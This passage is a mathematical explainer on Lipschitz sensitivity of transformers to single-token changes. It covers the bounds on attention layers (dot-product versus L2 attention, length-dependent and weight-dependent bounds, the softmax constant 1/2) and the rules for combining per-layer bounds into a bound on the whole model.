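# Lipschitz sensitivity of transformers to single-token changes, and certified output bounds

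## Tokens, embeddings and the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function limits how fast its output can change when its input changes. Researchers use it to measure how sensitive a neural network is, and sometimes to prove that the network's answer stays the same under every input change up to a certain size. Much of that work concerns images, where a pixel can get slightly brighter. Text changes in discrete steps, such as from a 7 to an 8. The constant still applies to transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, because they first turn each piece of text into a list of numbers. The lists for 7 and 8 lie some distance apart, and the Lipschitz constant limits how far the output can move per unit of that distance.

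### From text to the next token

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A.X K2, a Korean model from August 2026, has a vocabulary of 163,840 entries, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Models split text differently. For example, Llama 2 represents the number 13 as two tokens and Llama 3 as one, according to *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025).

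Each token has an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers that the model looks up in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Training sets these numbers. To represent token order, the model also adds a vector that depends on the token's position or, in many current models, rotates vectors inside attention by an angle that depends on the position.

A stack of layers then updates the vectors, one per position. Each layer has two blocks, and the first is attention. It multiplies every position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, compares each query with the keys, turns the comparison scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

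$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and $M$ is a mask that gives later positions zero weight, so that a token can affect only its own position and those after it. Attention is the only operation that mixes positions, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out in its summary of the architecture. A changed digit can therefore affect the prediction at the end of a prompt only through attention. The second block, the feed-forward block, works on each position separately, applying a matrix, a simple nonlinear function and then another matrix.

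Transformers also use residual connections and layer normalization to keep the numbers in a manageable range. A residual connection adds a block's output to its input, $x + \mathrm{block}(x)$, so each block adjusts its input instead of replacing it. Layer normalization subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$ and rescales with learned parameters: $\gamma \odot (h-\mu)/\sigma + \beta$. The original transformer normalized after each residual connection, but normalizing before each block is now more common, according to *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024). In both designs, the vectors that enter attention have bounded length.

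After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, a raw score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these into probabilities, $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Decoding then selects one token. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit. Sampling draws at random, often only from the $k$ most probable tokens (top-k) or from the smallest set whose probabilities total at least $p$ (top-p). The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again.

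### The constant, global and local

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

holds for all inputs $x$ and $y$ in a given set. Take $f(x) = x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 5. The inputs 4 and 5 give 16 and 25, a ratio of 9, and pairs closer to 5 bring the ratio as near to 10 as one likes, so the constant is 10. Over all real numbers the same function has no finite constant at all. The choice of set is thus part of the definition, and with transformers it turns out to be the part that causes the trouble.

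Any number above $L$ also satisfies the inequality. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a Lipschitz bound, which is any number that satisfies the inequality, from the Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest such number. Computing the exact constant of a neural network is hard even for simple architectures, so most published figures are bounds. A large bound may mean that the network is sensitive, or only that the bound is far above the constant.

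The Lipschitz constant over a whole set is a worst case, while the local Lipschitz constant describes the neighbourhood of one input. For a differentiable function, the local constant is the operator norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives. This norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. For $x^2$, the local constant is 2 at $x = 1$ and 10 at $x = 5$. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) states that the global constant is the supremum of the local ones. For this to hold on a smaller set, the set should be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains. The embeddings of real tokens are isolated points, so they don't form a convex set. The Jacobian at the embedding of "7" gives the rate at which the output starts to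 change as the vector moves away from "7", but it doesn't determine the output at "8".

Some papers use "local" differently. For example, *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) takes the supremum over a small ball around a data point, which is at least as large as the Jacobian norm at the centre.

### Distances between prompts

A prompt of $n$ tokens is a sequence of $n$ vectors, $X = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and there is more than one reasonable way to say how far apart two such sequences are. For a single vector the usual choice is the Euclidean norm $|x_i|$, its ordinary length. For a whole input Castin and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, which treats the sequence as one long vector:

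$$\|X\|_F = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n |x_i|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

Newhouse and colleagues instead take the maximum over positions, so a change of size 1 at every position counts the same as a change of size 1 at one position. They also measure each vector by its root mean square, which is the Euclidean length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Such rescaling is harmless, but it changes the Lipschitz constant, so constants from different papers can rarely be compared directly. For example, in a model of width 4,096 with 163,840 logits, a constant of 1 with root mean square used for both input and output is a Euclidean constant of $\sqrt{163{,}840/4{,}096}$, or about 6.3.

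The single-token constant $L_i$ is the supremum, over all contexts and all changes to $x_i$ alone, of the ratio of output change to embedding change. Under the Frobenius norm, it cannot exceed the constant for the whole input. If $X$ and $X'$ differ only at position $i$, the other positions contribute nothing to the norm, so $\|X - X'\|_F = |x_i - x_i'|$. $L_i$ is therefore the supremum of the same ratio over a subset of the pairs that define the whole-input constant.

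Changes to several tokens add up. To get from $X$ to $Y$, change one position at a time and apply the triangle inequality to the chain of outputs:

$$\|f(X) - f(Y)\| \le \sum_i L_i\,|x_i - y_i|$$

If each $L_i$ is 4 and three embeddings move by 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the output moves by at most 8. For this argument to work, each $L_i$ must be a supremum over contexts rather than a local constant at the original prompt, because the second change happens in a prompt that the first has already altered.

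The sum also shows that the whole-input constant is at most $\sqrt n$ times the single-token constant under the Frobenius norm and at most $n$ times under the maximum norm. A function that adds up 10,000 numbers, one per position, reaches both limits. Its single-token constant is 1, its Frobenius constant is 100 and its constant under the maximum norm is 10,000. The single-token constant is the relevant one for bounding the effect of a single changed digit.

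*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantity closely related to the single-token constant. It defines sensitivity as the largest change in output from swapping one token at any position except the last, without dividing by the distance between the embeddings. By the same chain argument, the change in output from $K$ swaps is at most $K$ times the bound for one swap.

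### Real tokens and the vectors between them

All these constants let embeddings move freely through space, and no typed prompt does that. The token-restricted constant compares real prompts only. With $e(v)$ for the embedding of token $v$, it is the maximum of

$$\frac{\|f(s) - f(s')\|}{|e(v) - e(w)|}$$

over all prompts $s$ and $s'$ that differ at one position, where $s$ has $v$ and $s'$ has $w$. Any vector that the model adds for position is the same in both and cancels. Two tokens with exactly the same embedding would give zero over zero, but they also give identical outputs, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, observe, so such a pair can be left out.

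This maximum is always finite, because a vocabulary has finitely many tokens, a model accepts prompts only up to some length, and a finite list of finite ratios has a largest member. The list can be far too long to check in full. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with a context of one million tokens, which would allow roughly $10^{5{,}200{,}000}$ prompts of full length with a vocabulary as large as A.X K2's. The constant over all vectors need not be finite, and standard attention by itself does not have a finite one.

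*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this hardly matters in practice, because the real input space is finite, hence bounded, and attention has a finite constant on a bounded set. The constant is indeed finite, but a ball large enough to hold every token embedding also holds infinitely many vectors that belong to no token, and the largest ratio of output change to input change may occur among those. For example, the function $\sin(200\pi x)$ is zero at every whole number, so its constant over the whole numbers is 0, but over the interval from 0 to 1 it is about 628. The definitions allow a transformer to behave the same way between its token embeddings.

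The inequality therefore runs one way:

$$\text{token-restricted} \le \text{single-token} \le \text{whole-input} \le \text{any Lipschitz bound}$$

These comparisons use the Frobenius norm on the input and a set of vectors that includes the tokens. A bound proved for all vectors in a ball covers every token swap within it. If a single pair of real tokens has a large ratio of output change to input change, all the other constants must be at least that large. But a huge bound, or even a huge true constant over the ball, does not imply that the model is sensitive to any edit a user could type. This matters for what follows because most of the mathematics is about continuous vectors, although the main interest is in tokens.

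Marro and colleagues tested how models respond to vectors that lie between token embeddings. They replaced the noun in "Are ★ red?" with mixtures of the embeddings for "apples" and "bananas", and the output of Llama 3 passed smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the mixture shifted towards "bananas". When they asked for the most common colour of the mixture, several models gave "green" at intermediate points, which is the answer for neither noun. So these models do compute something orderly between tokens, at least on the lines tested, and it is not always a blend of the outputs at the two ends. But results on lines between a few related nouns are weak evidence about the worst direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, which determines the Lipschitz constant.

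Another option is to count edits instead of measuring embedding distance. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, and gives a training method that keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1 in that distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial, calls this kind of work a first step for language. Counting edits fits the way text changes, but it doesn't account for how similar two tokens are, so replacing "7" with "8" counts the same as replacing it with "banana".

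### Which output

For most transformers, the logits vary continuously with the embeddings. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the vector at the final position, from which the model computes the logits, is a real-analytic function of the input embeddings. This is stronger than continuity because it rules out kinks as well as jumps. Their proof assumes a smooth nonlinear function in the feed-forward blocks and a small positive constant in the denominator of the normalization.

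The probabilities are also continuous, and they change less than the logits. Nair proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2, so if a model's logits have constant $L$, its probabilities have constant at most $L/2$. If the program first multiplies the logits by $\lambda$ (the inverse of the temperature), this bound becomes $\lambda L/2$. Softmax gets close to its worst case when two tokens split nearly all the probability equally. When one token has almost all of it, sizeable changes in the logits barely change the probabilities.

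The chosen token can change abruptly under greedy decoding, so no finite Lipschitz constant applies to it. Suppose "8" has a logit of 5.01 and "9" has 5.00. Raising the logit of "9" by 0.005 has no effect, but raising it by 0.02 changes the answer to "9". The model then predicts the next token from a different prompt, so the rest of the text can diverge too. Greedy decoding is the limit of sampling as the inverse temperature $\lambda$ grows, and the softmax's Lipschitz constant, $\lambda/2$, grows with it. Top-k sampling also has a jump when the tokens ranked $k$ and $k+1$ swap places, because the token that drops out of the top $k$ loses all its probability.

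Guarantees about the chosen token therefore have to be derived from the logits. The token cannot change while its margin, its lead over the other tokens, is larger than any shift the constant allows. The constant also means little without the margin. Newhouse and colleagues repeat an observation from earlier work that dividing all logits by $L$ turns any $L$-Lipschitz classifier into a 1-Lipschitz one. This division leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged and shrinks the margins by the same factor.

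In many of the largest current models, even the logits are discontinuous. A.X K2 and DeepSeek-V4 are mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer holds many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a scoring rule sends each vector to the few with the highest scores. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, analyse what happens where two experts tie for the last place. The layer is smooth on either side of such a boundary, but crossing it changes the set of active experts, and the output can jump however short the step. These boundaries have zero volume, but a randomly drifting input still reaches one with probability 1, and the path from one token's embedding to another's may cross several. A model with such a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant on any set of vectors that contains the boundary, but its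 token-restricted constant is still finite, as it is for any other model.

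## Bounding the sensitivity of an attention layer

Any bound on a transformer's sensitivity has to cover its attention layers, which carry the effect of a changed token to other positions. Attention layers are harder to bound than feed-forward blocks, whose matrices are fixed, because they average their inputs with weights that depend on those inputs.

### The three routes of a changed token

Consider one attention head, and let $Q$, $K$ and $V$ now stand for the learned matrices that turn an input vector into its query, key and value. The score of token $j$ at position $i$ is

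$$s_{ij} = \frac{(Qx_i)^\top (Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = x_j^\top A\, x_i, \qquad A = \frac{K^\top Q}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Softmax turns the scores at position $i$ into weights $P_{i1}, \dots, P_{in}$. The weighted average of the inputs is $\bar x_i = \sum_j P_{ij} x_j$, and the output at position $i$ is $f(X)_i = V \bar x_i$.

Now move a single token, number $m$, by a small vector $\varepsilon$. Castin and colleagues give the Jacobian for changes to all tokens at once. For one token, it reduces to

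$$\delta f_i \;=\; \underbrace{P_{im}\, V\varepsilon}_{\text{value}} \;+\; \underbrace{P_{im}\, V(x_m - \bar x_i)\,(x_i^\top A^\top \varepsilon)}_{\text{key}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbf 1_{\{i=m\}}\, V C_i A\,\varepsilon}_{\text{query}}$$

where $C_i$ is the covariance matrix of the input vectors under the weights at position $i$, a measure of how spread out they are.

Suppose a 7 in the prompt becomes an 8. The digit's value vector changes, which changes what later positions average in. Its key also changes, which alters how much weight those positions give the digit. The change in its query affects only what the digit's own position collects from the other tokens. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) derives the same split, with the same indicator setting the query term to zero at every other position. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026)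 derives the split for causal attention, which masks later tokens, but combines the key and query terms into one "score pathway".

The key term can easily be larger than the value term. In a one-dimensional example with $V = 1$ and a weight $P_{im}$ of 0.2, the changed token lies 3 above the average, and its score rises by 2 per unit of change. If the token increases by 0.05, the value term shifts the output by $0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$. The score rises by 0.1, so the key term shifts the output by $0.2 \times 3 \times 0.1 = 0.06$.

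Both of these terms contain the factor $P_{im}$, so within one layer a token with almost no attention weight at a position has almost no effect there. The query term lacks this factor. It affects the last position directly only if the changed token is the last one, but it changes the vector that later layers use at the digit's position.

### No finite constant over all vectors

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when the input vectors can be arbitrarily long. Their proof uses a token's influence through its own query. If a token's vector is zero, its query and all its scores are zero, so it gives every token weight $1/n$, however long the other vectors are. The query term in the derivative is then proportional to the unweighted variance of the inputs, which can be arbitrarily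 large.

The effect appears with just three one-dimensional tokens, $0$, $s$ and $-s$, with $A = V = 1$. At the position of the zero token, the weights are one third each and the output is 0. The variance is $2s^2/3$ and the value route adds $1/3$, so the local sensitivity of this output to its own token is $(2s^2+1)/3$. That is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. With $s = 10$, moving the token from 0 to 0.01 increases the weight on the token at 10, and the output goes from 0 to about 0.67.

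The ratio of output change to input change falls as the token moves further. If the token moves all the way to 1, the output reaches almost exactly 10, and the ratio is 10 instead of 67, because nearly all the weight is already on the token at 10. Attention is steep when its weights are split between distant vectors and flattens once nearly all the weight is on one of them.

Only one token moves in this example, so the single-token constant is also infinite. The output changes at the moved token's own position, but once vectors have two dimensions, the key route can also make sensitivity unbounded at a later position. Let the tokens be $(0, s)$, $(0, -s)$ and $(s, 0)$ in that order, with $V$ the identity and $A$ a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by $-1$ and sets the second to zero. At the last position, the first two tokens tie with a score of 0 and the third has a score of $-s^2$,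 so for large $s$ the output is close to zero. Moving the first token to $(0.01, s)$ lowers its score by $0.01s$ and breaks the tie. For $s = 10$ the output moves by about 0.5, fifty times as far as the token did, and this factor grows as $s^2/2$.

Kim and colleagues also prove the theorem for vectors of any dimension and for every $p$-norm, and they show that adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not help. As a repair, they propose L2 attention, which scores tokens by distance instead of by dot product:

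$$P_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{|Qx_i - Kx_j|^2}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

For this version to have a finite constant, $Q$ and $K$ must be the same matrix, and each head needs one extra multiplication by $Q^\top Q/\sqrt{d_k}$. With $Q = K$, every token is at distance zero from itself, so its score at its own position is always substantial. The weight of a token at distance $t$ shrinks like $e^{-t^2}$, so distant tokens can't have a large combined weight unless there are very many of them, and $n$ tokens together matter only up to a squared distance of roughly $\log n$. In the example with tokens 0, 10 and $-10$, the zero token has nearly all the weight at its own position, and the sensitivity is about 1 instead of 67.

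The resulting bound grows with $\log n$ when we measure a change by its largest entry, and with $\sqrt n \log n$ under the Frobenius norm. Kim and colleagues write the logarithmic factor as $4\phi^{-1}(n-1)$ with $\phi(x) = x e^{x+1}$, which grows only from about 18 for 1,000 tokens to 42 for a million.

Replacing dot-product attention with L2 attention loses some accuracy at a given depth. Kim and colleagues trained small character-level language models on the Penn Treebank. With four layers and a fixed learning rate, the test loss was 1.032 for dot-product attention and 1.040 for L2 attention with $Q = K$. It rose to 1.135 when they also divided each L2 attention layer by its bound to force the Lipschitz constant below 1. Adding layers closed most of the gap. The best losses at any depth were 1.017 for dot-product attention, 1.008 for L2 attention and 1.029 for the scaled L2 version. Both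 L2 models trained with 18 layers, whereas the dot-product model failed beyond 10. These models are tiny by current standards, so the comparison doesn't show how L2 attention would affect accuracy in a large model.

### Vectors of limited length

The other option is to limit the length of the input vectors, as normalization does in practice. This makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but Kim and colleagues warned that a finite constant does not help if it is enormous, and that finding a tight bound would take substantial mathematical work.

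Castin and colleagues did much of that work. If every input vector has length at most $R$, then for attention without a mask

$$L \;\le\; \sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\Big(\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n\Big)^{1/2}$$

Here $L$ is the constant under the Frobenius norm, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\|V\|$ and $\|A\|$ are operator norms. $\|A\|$ limits how strongly the attention scores respond to the vectors. Luo and colleagues note that this bound improves on an earlier one by a factor of about $\sqrt n$.

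The proof bounds the value, key and query terms separately. At each position, the value term is at most $\|V\|$ times a weighted average of the token changes. The key and query terms each contain $\|A\|R^2$. One factor of $R$ comes from the rate at which scores change, and the other from the spread of the vectors being averaged, since points in a ball of radius $R$ have a covariance of norm at most $R^2$. Squaring the terms and summing over the $n$ output positions gives the $\sqrt n$ growth.

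For example, if $\|V\| = 1$, $\|A\| = 0.5$, $R = 2$ and $n = 100$, then $\|A\|^2R^4 = 0.25 \times 16 = 4$, the bracket is $4 \times 401 + 100 = 1{,}704$, its square root is 41.3, and the bound is about 71. Quadrupling the number of tokens doubles the bound to 143. Doubling the length of the vectors instead nearly quadruples it, to 278.

For causal attention, Castin and colleagues prove the same formula with $n+1$ in place of $4n+1$, which lowers the bound in the example from 71 to 39. Their proof also gives $n+1$ without a mask, so the difference does not mean that masking makes attention less sensitive. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* derives the alternative bound $\|V\|\sqrt n\,(1+2\|A\|R^2)$, which is 50 in the example. This bound is always below the $4n+1$ version, but for long inputs it is below the $n+1$ version only when $\|A\|R^2$ is less than about 0.45.

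Castin and colleagues also give a bound that does not depend on $n$ at all, for very long inputs:

$$L \;\le\; \|V\|\,(1+3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}$$

The table shows all four bounds for the values in the worked example.

| Bound | $n = 100$ | $n = 1{,}000$ | $n = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castin and colleagues, no mask | 71 | 226 | 714 |
| Castin and colleagues, causal | 39 | 123 | 387 |
| *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, no mask | 50 | 158 | 500 |
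| Castin and colleagues, very long inputs | 382 | 382 | 382 |

The length-free bound is the tightest only at the far right, and only because $\|A\|R^2$ is just 2 here. In pretrained BERT and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues estimate values between 100 and 1,000 for a related quantity that cannot exceed $\|A\|R^2$. At 100, the length-free bound is already about $10^{89}$, so the bounds with $\sqrt n$ are the useful ones for realistic inputs. Castin and colleagues also prove that some exponential growth in $R^2$ is unavoidable for any bound that covers every length.

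### One token can cause the growth with length

The growth with $\sqrt n$ is real in the worst case. For $V$ equal to the identity, Castin and colleagues prove that

$$L \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{1+(n-1)e^{-2R^2\gamma}}$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the real eigenvalues of $A$: it is the larger of minus the smallest one and one eighth of the largest. As long as $n$ is at most $1 + e^{2R^2\gamma}$, the constant is at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$. With $R^2\gamma$ at 100 or more, no realistic prompt is long enough to break this condition.

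Their construction changes only one token. It places that token at one end of a line and all the others together at a second point, chosen so that every other position puts nearly all its attention weight on the lone token. If the lone token moves, the outputs at the other $n-1$ positions move by about the same distance. Under the Frobenius norm, $n-1$ changes of size 1 have a total size of $\sqrt{n-1}$. The same arrangement works with a causal mask if the lone token comes first. So a layer's single-token constant can grow with context length just as its whole-input constant does.

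In this construction, though, no single output moves unusually far. The size of the change depends on how one adds up positions. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, measures the largest change at any one position instead, for both input and output, and obtains a bound with no $n$ in it. For one head it is

$$\|V\|\left(1+\frac{2R^2\|Q\|\,\|K\|}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

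The factor $\|Q\|\|K\|/\sqrt{d_k}$ is at least $\|A\|$. If the two are equal, the bound in the worked example is 5 for any number of tokens. A model predicts the next token from the final position alone, so this bound is closer to what a user would notice. The Frobenius bound is still needed if a later layer combines many positions that have all shifted a little.

Each output of the layer is $V$ times an average of vectors no longer than $R$, so no change of input can move it by more than $2R\|V\|$, which is 4 in the example. A Lipschitz constant of 5 therefore gives a tighter bound only for input changes smaller than 0.8.

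The worst case is also a poor guide to the local constant at a typical input. If all the tokens are identical and $V$ is the identity, the local constant is 1 at any length. If all the vectors of a fixed input are scaled up, the attention weights at each position usually concentrate on a single token. The key and query terms then vanish, and the local constant tends to at most $\|V\|\sqrt n$, which does not depend on $R$. The exceptions are inputs with exact ties for the highest score, such as the example with tokens 0, $s$ and $-s$. These inputs have zero volume, but a Lipschitz constant has to cover them and their neighbours.

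### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues measured how sensitivity grows on real text by running extracts from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news collection through BERT and GPT-2. They used ten extracts for every even length from 2 to 100 tokens, recorded the vectors entering a given attention layer, and computed the layer's local Lipschitz constant at those vectors. Each token has 768 numbers, so the Jacobian for 100 tokens is a 76,800 × 76,800 matrix. They avoided writing it out by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Jacobian and its transpose, which converges to the direction of greatest stretch.

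The local constant grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$ in two pretrained versions of BERT, one with a causal mask, and in a GPT-2 with random weights. At that rate, going from 2 to 100 tokens multiplies the constant by about 2.7, compared with 7.1 at the worst-case rate of $\sqrt n$. Growth did follow $\sqrt n$ on constructed inputs with one vector set apart from the rest, as in the proof. For BERT, these vectors were about as long as those from real text. For the random GPT-2, they had to be much longer to produce this growth, at 100 instead of about 28.

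Pretrained GPT-2 was the exception, since its constant could grow faster than $\sqrt n$ even on real text. This does not contradict the theorem, which holds for a fixed radius $R$. In GPT-2, the average length of the vectors after normalization changed with the number of tokens $n$, so $R$ changed with $n$ too. Castin and colleagues attribute this effect to GPT-2's learned position vectors.

These measurements cover at most 100 tokens and let all the tokens move at once, so they don't give the effect of one changed digit in a long prompt. The constructed inputs are also vectors fed directly into a layer, and there may be no text that produces them. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) computed exact Jacobians for the separate blocks of a trained language model. They found that attention and feed-forward blocks expand small disturbances, while normalization and residual connections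 counteract the expansion.

Real layers have many heads, so the usual bound multiplies each head's bound by the norm of that head's output matrix and adds the results. This bound is valid, but it covers the worst case, in which all heads respond most strongly to the same change and push the output in the same direction.

### Why softmax has a constant of 1/2

The bounds so far depend on the weight matrices and the size of the inputs, but not on where the attention actually goes. To include that, one needs to know how strongly softmax responds to a change in scores. If $p$ is the vector of softmax probabilities, the Jacobian is

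$$M(p) = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

The softmax Jacobian has diagonal entries $p_i(1-p_i)$ and off-diagonal entries $-p_ip_j$. Nair proves that the Lipschitz constant is 1/2 by summing the absolute values in each row. In row $i$, the off-diagonal entries contribute $p_i$ times the sum of the other probabilities, or $p_i(1-p_i)$, so the total is $2p_i(1-p_i)$. This is largest at $p_i = 1/2$, where it equals 1/2. The matrix is symmetric, so its columns have the same sums. A standard inequality bounds the operator norm in every $p$-norm by a weighted geometric mean of the largest row sum and the largest column sum. Both are at most 1/2, so the norm is too.

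The bound is exact when attention is split evenly between two tokens. Raising one score by a small amount and lowering the other by the same amount then changes each probability by half that amount. Many earlier papers used a constant of 1, which is valid but twice as large as necessary, and one used 1/4, which is too small. Nair also slightly disturbed the attention scores of real models and measured how much the probabilities changed relative to the scores. The largest ratio was 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B, so some heads come very close to the worst case on ordinary prompts.

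Attention can be sensitive to its input despite the constant 1/2. Scores are products of two input vectors, so they can change quickly when the vectors are long, and a small shift in weight between two distant vectors moves the average a long way. Together, these two effects produce the factor $R^2$.

### Bounds that use the attention weights

Softmax is often far from its worst case. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* turns this into a bound on the attention Jacobian at a given input:

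$$\|J(X)\| \;\le\; \|V\|\Big(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|M(P_i)\|\Big)$$

The term $\|P\|$ covers the value route. It is 1 when all weights are equal and at most $\sqrt n$, which it reaches when every position puts all its weight on the same token. The rest covers the key and query routes, and $P_i$ is the list of weights at position $i$. To avoid computing $\|M(P_i)\|$ exactly, the paper proves that

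$$\|M(p)\| \le p_{(1)}\big(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}\big)$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights. For weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, this gives $0.9 \times 0.15 = 0.135$, which happens to be the exact norm. The row-sum formula $2p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)})$ gives 0.18, and the general constant is 0.5. For equal weights on 100 tokens, the estimate is 0.01. Spreading attention evenly over many tokens therefore lowers this kind of sensitivity, just as concentrating it on one token does.

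On ViT-L, an image model, the estimate of the softmax norm had a mean relative error of 0.035, compared with 0.85 for the row-sum formula and 20.19 for using $p_{(1)}$. The full attention bound was tighter than the earlier ones across all heads and layers, for images split into 196 patches. One of those earlier bounds, from the Specformer method, is at least $n(n+1)\|X\|_F^2\|V\|$, which is over 4 million in the worked example with all 100 vectors at full length.

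The advantage is less certain for long texts. $\|X\|^2$ can be as large as $nR^2$, so the bound can grow in proportion to $n$, faster than $\sqrt n$. The bound also depends on the maximum over positions, so a single position with a large softmax norm can make the whole bound large. With $\|X\|^2 = nR^2 = 400$ in the worked example, the bound is at most 18 if every position has a softmax norm of 0.02 or less. If one position instead splits its weight evenly between two tokens, the bound is at least 201, well above the 71 given by the bound that ignores the weights.

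The same paper tested whether pushing attention away from undecided weights makes a model less sensitive. It added a penalty on the softmax norm while fine-tuning a smaller image model, ViT-B, on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled pictures. Accuracy under a standard attack that changes each pixel by up to 2/255 rose from 27.5% to 32.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. The local Lipschitz constant of the whole model also fell, so the attention weights seem to affect the model's sensitivity and not only the bound.

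Emadi finds much less room for improvement with a different measure. He asks how much total probability can move, summed over all tokens, if every score may change by up to one unit. For standard softmax, the exact answer per unit of small change is

$$\theta(p) = 4\max_S\, p(S)\big(1-p(S)\big)$$

where $S$ is any group of tokens and $p(S)$ its total weight. The result depends on whether the tokens can be divided into two groups of about equal weight. Equal weights on 100 tokens give $\theta = 1$, the maximum, although the Euclidean norm of the same softmax Jacobian is only 0.01. Small changes to all 100 scores, up for half the tokens and down for the others, can add up to a large shift.

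In three training runs of a language model with 774 million parameters, attention became more concentrated, and the average largest weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174. But the median $\theta$ stayed at or above 0.995 in every layer Emadi sampled. Since his bound uses the largest $\theta$ in each head, including the weights improves it very little. The runs covered only 2,000 updates early in training, and attention could concentrate further later. Some positions already had much lower values: in the middle layer, the 5th percentile of $\theta$ was between 0.26 and 0.58, depending on the run.

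Neither measure fits a single changed token exactly. At a later position, changing one earlier token alters only one score, and the attention weights change by a total of $2p(1-p)$ per unit change in that score, where $p$ is the changed token's weight. This is the same as Nair's row sum. For a token with weight 0.01, it is about 0.02, about fifty times less than $\theta$ allows when the weights are equal.

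A bound that uses the attention weights at one prompt holds only at that prompt, like any local constant. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.99 and 0.01, so the softmax norm is about 0.02. If changing a digit raises the lower score by 9.2 relative to the other, the two weights are reversed and the norm at the new prompt is again about 0.02. But between the two embeddings, the weights pass through 0.5 and 0.5, where the norm is 25 times higher. A guarantee for the change must either cover that point or compare the two prompts directly. For this reason, Emadi sets $\theta$ to its maximum of 1 in the bound he proves for whole sets of inputs.

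## From single layers to a bound on the whole model

A change to one token passes through dozens of attention and feed-forward blocks before it reaches the logits, and each block can amplify it. The usual way to bound the total effect is to bound each component separately and combine the bounds.

### Rules for combining layers

When one function follows another, their constants multiply. If $f$ moves its output at most 3 times as far as its input, and $g$ at most 2 times, then $g(f(x))$ moves at most 6 times as far as $x$:

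$$\mathrm{Lip}(g\circ f) \le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\mathrm{Lip}(f)$$

A residual connection passes the input's own change along and adds the block's response to it, so

$$\mathrm{Lip}(x + g(x)) \le 1 + \mathrm{Lip}(g)$$

Both rules can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. Suppose $f$ doubles the first coordinate of a vector and halves the second, while $g$ does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but $g(f(x))$ is just $x$ and has a constant of 1. The product is exact only if $g$ stretches most in the direction that $f$ has stretched most. The residual rule assumes the worst case, in which the block's output changes in the same direction as its input. For $g(x) = -x/2$ it gives 1.5, although $x + g(x) = x/2$ has a constant of 0.5.

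These overestimates compound with depth. A model with 32 layers has 64 blocks with residual connections. If every block has a constant of 1, the bound is a product of 64 factors of $1 + 1$, which is $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Multiplying out the product gives one term for each route through the network, since a route can pass through each block or skip it. Luo and colleagues prove more generally that, for any network without loops, the constant is at most the sum, over all routes from input to output, of the product of the constants along the route. The model can reach the $2^{64}$ bound only if the changes arriving along all the routes point the same way. As Newhouse and colleagues point out, this happens if every block returns its input, because $x + x$ doubles at every step.

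### The constants of the components

The Lipschitz constant of a linear map is its operator norm. Bias terms don't affect it, because they cancel when two outputs are subtracted. A standard feed-forward block therefore has a constant of at most $c\,\|W_{\text{out}}\|\,\|W_{\text{in}}\|$, where $c$ is the constant of the nonlinear function between the matrices. Luo and colleagues list $c$ as 1 for ReLU, about 1.1 for Swish and about 1.13 for GELU.

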